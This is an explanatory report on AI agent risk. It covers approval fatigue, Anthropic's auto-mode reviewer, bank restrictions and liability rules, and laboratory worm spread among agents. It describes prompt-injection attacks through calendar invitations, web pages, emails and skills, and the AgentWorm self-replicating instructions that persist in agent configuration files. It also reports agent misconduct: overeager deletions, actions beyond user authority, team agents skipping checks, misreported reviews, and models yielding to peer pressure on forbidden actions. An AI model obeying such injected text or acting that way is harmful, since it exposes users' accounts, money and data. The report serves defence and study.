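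The other explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

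Fatigue could explain the drop, but not why more than 80% of testers approved the command near the start. Some may not have understood it. Others may not have cared, since the code was not theirs and nothing they valued was at risk. A programmer working on a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to do badly.

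Each explanation is probably right for some prompts. People correctly learn that most requests are harmless, which makes them worse at spotting the rare harmful one.

### Letting a model approve instead

Anthropic was defending the change to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of the company's plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

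Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review. For other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so a persuasive argument from the agent can't sway its decision. Grigorev didn't have that protection. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

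In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from the company's own employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. When it let an overeager action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not clearly permit overwriting the shared history. The same ambiguity causes the agent's own mistakes, and Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

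Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Auto mode is very likely an improvement for someone who approves every prompt without reading it. It is a worse choice for someone who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the new default, unlike OpenClaw's, risky actions get some review even if the user never opens the settings.

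### Why teams of agents check less

Some products divide a task among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents often checked less than one agent working alone.

In the main test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents that could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

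With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs on its own or in one team task is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in another team.

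The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When an agent did notice, it was less likely to fix the problem if the cause lay outside its own part. Staying within an assigned task is often good behaviour in an agent, as the overeager deletions show, but in a team it can mean that nobody checks the whole program.

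The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team in the sepsis task, averaged over models. The last column gives the share of that improvement statistically accounted for by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
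| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's part. The specification hardly affected how often agents checked, and it seems to have worked by making each of them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety.

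All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. On the news task, the link between checking and safety was weaker. The two goals also conflicted by design, so a lower safety score may partly reflect a preference for saving money. Still, the advice takes little effort to follow. If the surveyors use one agent to read invoices, another to match them to jobs and a third to schedule payments, one of them should be assigned to check the final payment against the original invoice.

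*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the problem varies by model. When models had to check the work of sixteen teammates for misconduct, Argon wrongly reported no problems in 6% of runs, while Astra and Sol checked every log in every run. Agreement among teammates can also make a model less likely to refuse. Opus 5.5 never allowed a forbidden extra attempt when one teammate asked for it, but did so in up to 6% of runs when others supported the request.

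### Surveys of "rogue" agents in firms

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a much higher rate of trouble than any of the figures above suggest. According to the headline, the agents affected the firms' business or their customers. TechRadar tagged the article with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems. If Dataiku commissioned the survey, it stood to gain from a worrying result.

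A bigger problem is that "rogue" can mean very different things. Tom's Hardware used it for the deletion of a professor's lecture notes, and TechTarget used it for models that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. A manager answering a survey might use it for an agent that offered a customer the wrong discount. There is no good evidence that the agent had aims of its own in any of the three deletion cases above. The "over half" figure also counts firms rather than actions, so a company whose agents sent one bad email in a million actions would count the same as a company that lost its database.

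Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* instead collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it has a similar commercial interest. A collection of cases can show what goes wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents did the same kind of work without an accident. Minor losses also rarely become public, and a dramatic one may appear in several collections. To estimate a rate, a survey would have to ask a random sample of firms how much work their agents did and how often specific events occurred, such as staff having to restore data from a backup.

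## Personal agents in homes and bank accounts

The surveying office's manager might like the agent enough to set one up at home. It would read the family's mail, order groceries, check the bank balance and unlock the front door for a courier. The software and its defaults could be the same as in the office, but nobody at home would be responsible for looking after it.

### What changes at home

Larger companies have administrators who can block a risky setting for everyone. At home, the person who installs the agent is usually also its main user, and manages its settings and fixes its problems. Nobody else checks what the agent can access or removes access it no longer needs, so it may keep the login for a shop the family stopped using years ago.

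Households also share devices. A family tablet often stays logged in to one adult's accounts, and a kitchen speaker may take requests from anyone in the room. The speaker's agent can become a confused deputy, using one adult's permissions on behalf of a child or a visitor. OpenClaw's shared session causes a similar problem in text. The manager and a partner may each be able to get the agent to repeat what the other said. The harm would usually be minor, but it could be serious for someone planning to leave an abusive partner.

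One agent at home may have access to mail, payments and door locks, which offices usually keep on separate systems, often under different people. The mailbox is probably the most sensitive of these. Many services send password reset links by email, so an agent that can open mail and follow links could get into accounts its owner never connected to it. Banks often send one-time login codes by text or email to check that the customer has their phone or mailbox as well as the password. An agent that has the password and can read these messages can pass both checks by itself.

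### How an agent logs in as the customer

The simplest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to let it use the customer's login. The customer can type the user name and password into a chat, save them where the agent can use them, or log in and let the agent take over the browser.

The agent opens the bank's website and fills in the login form. If the bank asks for a one-time code, the customer gives it to the agent or the agent finds it in the customer's messages. The bank's server checks the details and returns a session token, a piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The server treats anyone who holds the token as the customer.

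When the agent pays a bill, the server receives an amount, a recipient and a valid token. It can use these to check whether the account may make the payment, but not whether the customer chose it, the agent misread an invoice, or the agent followed instructions in a stranger's email.

Banks have some clues that an agent is using a customer's account. An agent running in a data centre connects from an unusual address, and software may fill in forms faster than a person could. These clues are weaker when the agent uses the customer's own computer and browser. Blocking everything that looks automated could also shut out customers who rely on accessibility software. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based largely on unnamed sources, reports that many banks generally can't tell whether an agent's activity follows the user's instructions. One executive said it was hard even to tell one agent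 from another.

### Access through the bank's own interface

The alternative is a connection that the bank provides for other companies' software, often called open banking. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share, and the bank issues a separate token to the named service. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already work this way, often through a data aggregator such as Plaid, which connects many banks to many apps.

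| | Shared password | Bank's own interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | almost anything the customer can do online | only what the permission covers, often just reading |
| What the bank sees | what looks like the customer | a named service with its own token |
| How the customer stops it | change the password and end open sessions | withdraw that one permission |
| What a thief gains | control of the account | the data or actions the token allows |

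Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Users can link accounts through Plaid and get guidance based on their balances, transactions and investments, according to the Fortune article *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026).

Read-only access to a bank account prevents the agent from making payments through that connection, but it doesn't keep the data private. If the same agent reads email from strangers and can send messages, it still has Willison's "lethal trifecta", and an instruction hidden in one of those emails could make it send the family's bank statements to someone else. The agent might also have another way to pay, such as a card saved in the browser.

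An agent's permissions can also fall between read-only access and full control. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Hong reports that the assistants could prepare trades and savings plans, but users had to approve the trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits kept a fooled assistant from emptying the account, but customers could still approve a bad trade without reading it, as many people do with approval prompts.

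When an agent shops for a customer, a bank can replace the customer's card number with a one-time stand-in. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* describes a checkout system of this kind that JPMorgan and the e-commerce company Mirakl were testing with selected retailers. A thief could do little with a stolen stand-in, but the bank can't tell from it whether the customer wanted the item. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same gap, in which a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

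### The October 2026 restrictions

On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because that was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Other banks announced limits within days. On October 22, Mills reported that major banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Several of the restrictions came before that report, although some headlines made them look like a reaction to it.

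The public statements are narrower than the coverage suggests. The table separates them from what unnamed sources told reporters.

| Company | What it said publicly | What unnamed sources added |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | blocks agents it detects using customers' credentials; supports data sharing through open banking | is among the banks working to contain agent risks |
| Citi | does not let outside agents log in or make transactions; still allows limited read-only sharing | nothing specific |
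| Bank of America | limits agents' access to deposits until it is clear who is liable | is among the banks working to contain agent risks |
| Morgan Stanley | has not seen rogue agents on its platforms | has begun blocking outside agents |
| Wells Fargo | no statement in Mills's report | is among the banks working to contain agent risks |
| Charles Schwab | blocks unauthorised agents, but "not many" | nothing specific |

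The Citi and Bank of America entries come from *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which summarises the Financial Times and a CNBC interview. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026), which appears to be a Reuters story, reports that Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he gets a daily count of blocked agents. He thought the number was low because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives. His remark is the best public clue to how common the practice is, but it covers only the agents that one brokerage blocked.

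JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks only "some" of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The bank said it was working on a safer way for agents to connect.

The most alarming claim is that some agents tried to take actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. The claim comes from Mills's unnamed sources, and EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The same article says banks usually can't tell whether a customer directed an agent, which makes it hard for them to establish that an agent acted on its own. An agent that phones a call centre unexpectedly may be following a vague request to "sort out" a charge. Mills also says that in most cases of unauthorised access, the customer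 had willingly shared the login, so "unauthorised" meant that the bank had not agreed to the access.

None of these reports documents a customer who lost money. This is weak evidence that losses are rare, because banks seldom publish individual fraud cases and customers may not know that an agent was responsible. The $441,000 transfer in Wang and colleagues' incident collection involved a crypto wallet, where no bank could stop or reverse the payment.

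Hong also mentions a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three open-source agents to break into at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Stopping customers' agents from logging in would not have prevented these thefts, because the agents were the criminals' own.

### Who pays for a payment nobody wanted

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. A customer who waits longer can lose up to $500, and one who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can lose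 whatever the thief takes after that.

Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, this holds even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a man gives his brother a debit card to withdraw $50 and the brother takes $500, the man bears the loss.

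Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password with an agent shifts liability to the customer. A banking source quoted by Dunya News agrees that transactions made with a shared password can't count as unauthorised, and JPMorgan executives have warned that customers could be liable. So a customer who lets an agent pay the electricity bill will probably bear the loss if the agent pays the wrong company, unless the recipient returns the money or the agent's maker agrees to cover it.

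Regulation E was not written with AI agents in mind. It refers to a "person" who receives access, and software isn't a person. A bank could argue that the customer bears the loss, either because the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer made the transfer, or because the customer gave access to the company that runs the agent.

It is harder to say who pays when a stranger's hidden instruction causes the agent to send the stranger money. The customer never gave the attacker access. US regulators have said that a transfer is unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing login details and then uses them, and a customer could argue that hijacking an agent is much the same. The bank could answer that the login came from an agent the customer had chosen to trust. The customer's argument seems stronger here than after an ordinary mistake by the agent, because an outsider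 caused the payment and received the money. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Some banks have tried to use their terms to settle who bears these losses. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported such warnings in November, and *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a business blog, names Citi, PNC and Citizens. A bank's terms can remind customers of the shared-access exception, but customers can't sign away the Act's protections, so the terms can't make them pay for a transfer that the law counts as unauthorised. In December, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were shifting these losses unfairly.

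It is usually safer to give a shopping agent a credit card with a low limit than access to the current account. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, although a purchase by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A credit card customer can also dispute a charge before paying it, whereas a debit payment has already left the account. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so the surveying office would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law, which usually protects account holders less.

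In the European Union, the payment services directive (PSD2) generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments and limits the customer's share of the loss to €50. The limit does not apply if the customer was grossly negligent with their login details. A bank might argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent, and whether that argument succeeds could depend on how the agent stored the password and what the bank had told its customers.

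### Security or competition

The banks' security argument is strongest against password sharing, because a password gives the agent far more power than it needs and hides the agent from the bank's controls. A group of global banks has warned more broadly that shopping agents could expose card details and spread faster than consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

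Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment company Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay an average of 0.1% in the US, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

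A household that keeps $10,000 in an average checking account would gain roughly $320 to $490 a year from the same move. Most people could do this themselves but don't get round to it, so an agent that did it for them would be useful. Supporters of open access to bank data argue that customers should be able to choose who helps them with their money, and that banks should not use security to protect cheap deposits. Banks reply that deposits fund lending, and the Apollo economist agreed that losing them could affect the wider financial system. Regulators may have good reason to worry about this, but it is a separate issue from whether an agent is safe.

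The dispute over access to bank data predates the current agents. In July 2025, a JPMorgan employee complained in a memo that aggregators requested customers' data several times a day, even when the customers weren't using the app. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) compares this with Bank of America data showing that most people log on about twice every three days. In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access. A large aggregator can afford such a fee more easily than a new competitor can, so even a secure interface can restrict competition if the bank sets the price.

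On the evidence so far, the banks are right to block shared passwords, but they have a weaker case for refusing every kind of payment permission. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the big banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Scalable Capital's design suggests that a bank can let agents prepare transactions while a person makes the final decision. European law goes further and gives licensed companies a right to start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. US banks do not have to allow this.

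US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, Albu reports, though some officials think the law needs to be clearer about how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when it goes wrong. Meta is working with the customer service company Sierra on Poppy, a standard for how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. The standard would help a bank recognise an honest agent, but a malicious one could still pretend to be the customer.

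### Agents that banks run themselves

Banks are expanding their own use of agents while keeping outside ones away. Mahoning Matters' *JPMorgan executive says only regulation is keeping AI in check* reports that 80 services at JPMorgan use agents in their workflow and that Citi lets employees build agents on an internal platform called Arc. In June 2026, JPMorgan said it planned to introduce agents that could work for an hour or two without human input later that year, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026).

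Banks may have good reason to treat their own agents differently from their customers' agents. A bank can give its own agent a separate identity, restrict it to certain records and log everything it does, but it can't do any of this with an agent that logs in with a customer's password. If the bank's own agent made a wrong payment, the bank would also find it much harder to blame the customer, who would not have shared any credentials. But a bank's agent may have access to many people's accounts, so one badly set permission could affect far more customers than the same mistake with one family's agent.

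InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* quotes an analyst who said banks still used agents mainly for internal purposes and kept a person involved when customers were affected. Morgan Stanley said its agents would not make portfolio decisions on their own. The article also reports concern among regulators and bank executives that agents are getting access to internal systems before the rules for overseeing them are finished.

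Financial supervisors have started to give firms guidance on AI agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or misuse sensitive data, and that firms might struggle to reconstruct what an agent had done. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person has to be involved. The report created no new legal duties. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed broader guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, including agents, and match their controls to the risk of each one.

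Both approaches are suited to the weaknesses that Microsoft found in office agents, such as forgotten agents and borrowed credentials. They are less useful to a customer whose agent comes from a technology company. It remains unclear whether US financial market regulators can supervise an outside agent that makes transactions or gives investment advice.

There is little public evidence that banks' own agents have caused harm. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI voice system for customer calls, then reversed the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed, but no money went missing. Meta's support assistant, which sent reset links for other people's accounts, is a more relevant warning for banks. A bank that let a service agent reset logins or change a customer's phone number would need to check that the person asking owns the account,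 which Meta's system did not do.

### Calendar invitations and household devices

In the best-known demonstration of an attack on a home assistant, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair sent Google Calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the text (*Invitation Is All You Need*, 2025). When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's events, the assistant read the invitation and followed the instructions. In an apartment with connected devices, it switched off the lights, opened the window shutters and turned on the boiler. Some of these actions happened only after the user's next harmless message, so a victim would have had little reason to connect them with the calendar.

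The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and phone versions and Google Assistant. In some, the assistant deleted appointments, revealed the user's location or started a video call. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks. This figure reflects their judgement of how likely and serious each threat was, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

The attack relied on Google Calendar's long-standing default of adding invitations from unknown senders, which users can restrict to people they know. The user must also have linked the home devices to the assistant, which is the main reason to have a home assistant. An outsider then needed only the user's email address. The lights and boiler received the command from the owner's own assistant, so they could not detect that it came from an invitation.

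The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, six months before they published. Google said it knew of no real attacks and added several defences, including filters for injected text and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers reassessed the threats with these defences in place and rated the remaining risk from very low to medium.

That was a good response, but it did not end attacks through the calendar. In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that an invitation could make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and write the summary into a new event that the attacker might be able to read. Google fixed this as well. The second attack did not involve a household device or an obviously dangerous action, since creating calendar events is part of the assistant's normal work. Asking for confirmation works well for unlocking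 a front door, which people rarely do remotely, but users would soon tire of confirming every calendar entry.

Published tests of home assistants are much rarer than tests of coding agents, and the strong recent results for coding don't transfer directly to homes. A coding agent's mistake, such as a wrong file, can often be undone, but a door left unlocked overnight may cause harm before the owner locks it in the morning. Many smart locks require a PIN before an assistant can open them. This protection works only if the agent doesn't know the PIN, so it is safer not to store it in the agent's memory or send it in a chat.

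### Browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks for its user, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and their bank. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent can read a forum comment in one tab and open the user's mailbox in the next.

Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this in August 2025 with Perplexity's Comet. They asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained a hidden instruction. Comet retrieved the user's email address and a one-time login code from the mailbox and posted both where the attacker could see them. The attack exploited the weakness of one-time codes described above, because the code proved only that the agent could read the mail.

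The same month, the security company Guardio tested Comet without using hidden text. In one test, the agent visited a fake Walmart shop and, in some runs, bought a watch using the saved address and card details. In another, it read a fraudulent email that claimed to come from Wells Fargo, followed the link and opened a false login page for the user. A person might have noticed the odd sender, but the agent's summary left it out, so the user saw only what looked like a routine task from the bank.

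Newer models resist attacks better. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on an early version of its Chrome agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, the agent deleted a user's mail because an email claimed this was necessary for security. By November, Anthropic put the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards at about 1%, against an attacker who could adapt and try repeatedly. The much higher figures for Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks came from a different test, so they don't show that the later model was worse. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and none measures how often browser agents are attacked in practice.

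OpenAI trained an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser and found a similar problem. In one example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the attack, but said in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

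Users can limit the damage an agent can do by running it in a separate browser profile, which has its own logins and saved cards. In a new profile, an agent comparing washing machines isn't logged in to the user's bank, which it doesn't need for that task. But someone has to set up the second profile. A browser agent that starts in the user's everyday profile has access to every account logged in there from its first task.

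## The same settings on many machines

A browser agent that starts in a user's everyday profile puts one household's accounts at risk. If a maker ships that setting to a million households, an attacker who finds a web page that fools one agent can probably use it on many of the others. These failures tend to be correlated because they share a cause.

### Two fleets with the same average loss

Imagine two fleets of 1,000 agents, with each agent running in a different small office. Every agent has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs its office $10,000. In the first fleet, the failures have unrelated causes, such as a vague request in one office and a forged invoice in another. In the second fleet, all the agents have the same flaw, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker discovers it and all 1,000 fail.

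| | Unrelated causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a year without any failure | about 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures in a year | less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Loss in a very bad year | about $200,000 | $10 million |

Most real fleets fall between independent and perfectly correlated failures. If N agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ]). For these fleets it is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 100 when ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, so correlation matters even when the agents aren't identical.

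The surveying office faces the same 1% risk in either fleet, so it has little reason to pay extra to be in the first one. The difference matters to an insurer, or to a repair firm that can help ten offices in a year but not 1,000 in a week. A few years without a failure are weak evidence that the second fleet is safe, because it has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one.

Shared settings attract attackers. The Mirai botnet, for example, spread by logging in to devices that still had their factory passwords. When agents exchange messages, one compromised agent may also be able to infect the next.

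### The AgentWorm experiment

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) demonstrated a worm called Morris II in the laboratory, a text that made simple AI email assistants reproduce it and send it on.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on several unmodified copies of OpenClaw's March 2026 version. They ran the copies on one computer in a closed network, where the agents could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. An infected agent persuades another to save the attacker's instructions among its own standing instructions. The second agent then follows the attacker's instructions whenever it restarts, and passes them on to agents it communicates with later.

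The instructions arrived through a web page, through a skill or directly in a message, and each came with one of three harmful tasks. The researchers tried each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the new agent saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and then spread the worm. Of all the trials, 63% succeeded.

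| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

The choice of model made a large difference for attacks through web pages and messages, but four of the five models were almost equally vulnerable to attacks through skills. An office that switched from Minimax to GLM-5 would be much safer from web pages and messages but no safer from skills. Attackers also benefited from repeated attempts. Each trial allowed up to three, and the success rate against DeepSeek rose from 54% after the first to 78% after the last.

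Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them on its own. They remained after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. In another 90 trials, the researchers let the worm spread through a chain of up to five agents. It got 4.8 steps on average through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each model reworded the text slightly, which made it less convincing.

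Hermes Agent, which has different developers from OpenClaw, was also vulnerable. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original version every time but missed the adapted one.

None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Four were among the ten models OpenClaw users reached most often through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, so the choice was reasonable for early 2026. But the results don't show how an agent with a leading closed model would have performed.

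### How far a worm could spread

Zhang and colleagues also projected how such a worm might spread among 40,000 agents, the number of active OpenClaw instances the project reported in April 2026. They used an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch more than once. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability a, the attack success rate. Owners clean up a share γ of the infected agents each cycle, but the worm can infect those agents again.

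If I of the N agents are infected, the standard SIS equation is

dI/dt = β·I·(1 − I/N) − δ·I.

The first term counts new infections and shrinks as the worm runs out of healthy agents. The second counts clean-ups. *AgentWorm* sets β = ln(1 + k·a) and δ = −ln(1 − γ), which convert the rates per cycle into continuous ones. A small outbreak grows only if R0 = β/δ is greater than 1. It then levels off where the two terms balance, at

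I* = N·(1 − δ/β).

The baseline has five contacts and 5% clean-up per cycle. At the average success rate of 63%, β is about 1.42 and δ about 0.051, so R0 is about 28 and about 96% of the agents end up infected. Across the five models, R0 ranges from 21 to 32 and the infected share from 95% to 97%. With Minimax, the infected share nears its final level in seven or eight cycles.

The next table applies the formula to other values, again with a success rate of 63%.

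| Contacts per cycle | Infected in the long run, 5% clean-up | Infected in the long run, 50% clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

Faster clean-up and fewer contacts work much better together than separately. The worm keeps spreading if R0 > 1, which is the same as k·a > γ/(1 − γ). With five contacts, owners would have to clean up about 76% of infected agents every cycle to stop it by clean-up alone. If they cleaned up only 5%, the success rate would have to fall to about 1%.

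(The paper's graphs also use the label R0 for k·a, the number of new infections that one infected agent causes per cycle at the start. This is between 2.0 and 4.2 for the five models and leaves out clean-up, so it is not the threshold value.)

### Why the real spread would probably be slower

In the model, every agent meets the same number of others, any agent can meet any other, and each meeting is equally dangerous. Real agents differ a lot in these respects. The surveyors' agent mostly deals with its owners and with suppliers who may have no agent at all, so five new agents per cycle seems high. A cycle also has no fixed length, so "seven or eight cycles" could be an afternoon or several months.

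The model's assumption that an agent is just as vulnerable after clean-up as before is also pessimistic. An owner who discovers a worm may turn on the sandbox or install an update, which would make the agent harder to infect again.

Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice and each step to succeed less often. In a busy channel, other messages compete for the agent's attention, and people may notice a strange request and intervene. Some owners have changed their default settings. Chat platforms also limit or moderate messages, which could truncate the worm's text.

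In one respect, the projection underestimates how far the worm would spread. It uses the share of trials in which all three stages succeeded, but an agent can spread the worm without carrying out the harmful task. With Kimi, 55% of trials reached the spreading stage, while 40% succeeded overall. Agents that spread the worm without doing the task would be harder to find because they would show no obvious damage.

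The projection is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how many agents a worm would infect. Even if the true number of contacts were one instead of five, occasional clean-up would leave most agents infected, as long as each contact was as likely to spread the worm as it was in the laboratory.

### Warnings, command limits and the sandbox

The researchers tested three sets of written warnings, based on advice that OpenClaw users share, with four of the five models. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside text as data lowered it to 53%. The strictest version also told the agent never to change its own configuration files at the request of a message, web page or skill, and the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials. The agent often read the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file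 and followed whichever was more specific.

By contrast, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can pass on ideas and instructions by persuading each other, but that a short warning about such messages made agents almost completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also convinced infected ones to delete the instructions.

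The two studies used different models and attacks. *Mind Viruses* relied mainly on persuasion in conversation, and its warning described that threat. AgentWorm disguised its text as routine setup and could also arrive in a skill that the agent was installing. A warning probably works best when it describes the attack the agent faces, but an owner can't know in advance what that attack will be.

OpenClaw's own limits on commands reduced AgentWorm's overall success rate to zero because the agent could no longer carry out the harmful task. But the worm still saved itself in 75% of trials and reached the spreading stage in 70%, almost as often as without the limits. An owner who saw no damage might wrongly conclude that the agent was clean.

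With the built-in sandbox on, the worm failed at every stage on every model. It could still fool the agent, but whatever the agent wrote stayed in a temporary container and never reached the real configuration files. This protection depends on how the owner sets up the sandbox. If the surveyors let the sandboxed agent write to its usual working folder so that it can update the job spreadsheet, they may also give a worm access to the files it needs.

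A sandbox on one machine also protects others, because an agent that can't catch the worm doesn't pass it on. Under the epidemic formula with five contacts per agent, ending an outbreak would require sandboxing about 98% of agents if owners cleaned up 5% of infections per cycle, and about 68% if they cleaned up half. Owners turning on the sandbox one at a time are unlikely to reach either level.

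### What public configuration files show

To find out how many owners use these protections, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub by April 27, 2026. They found 104 and could analyse 82.

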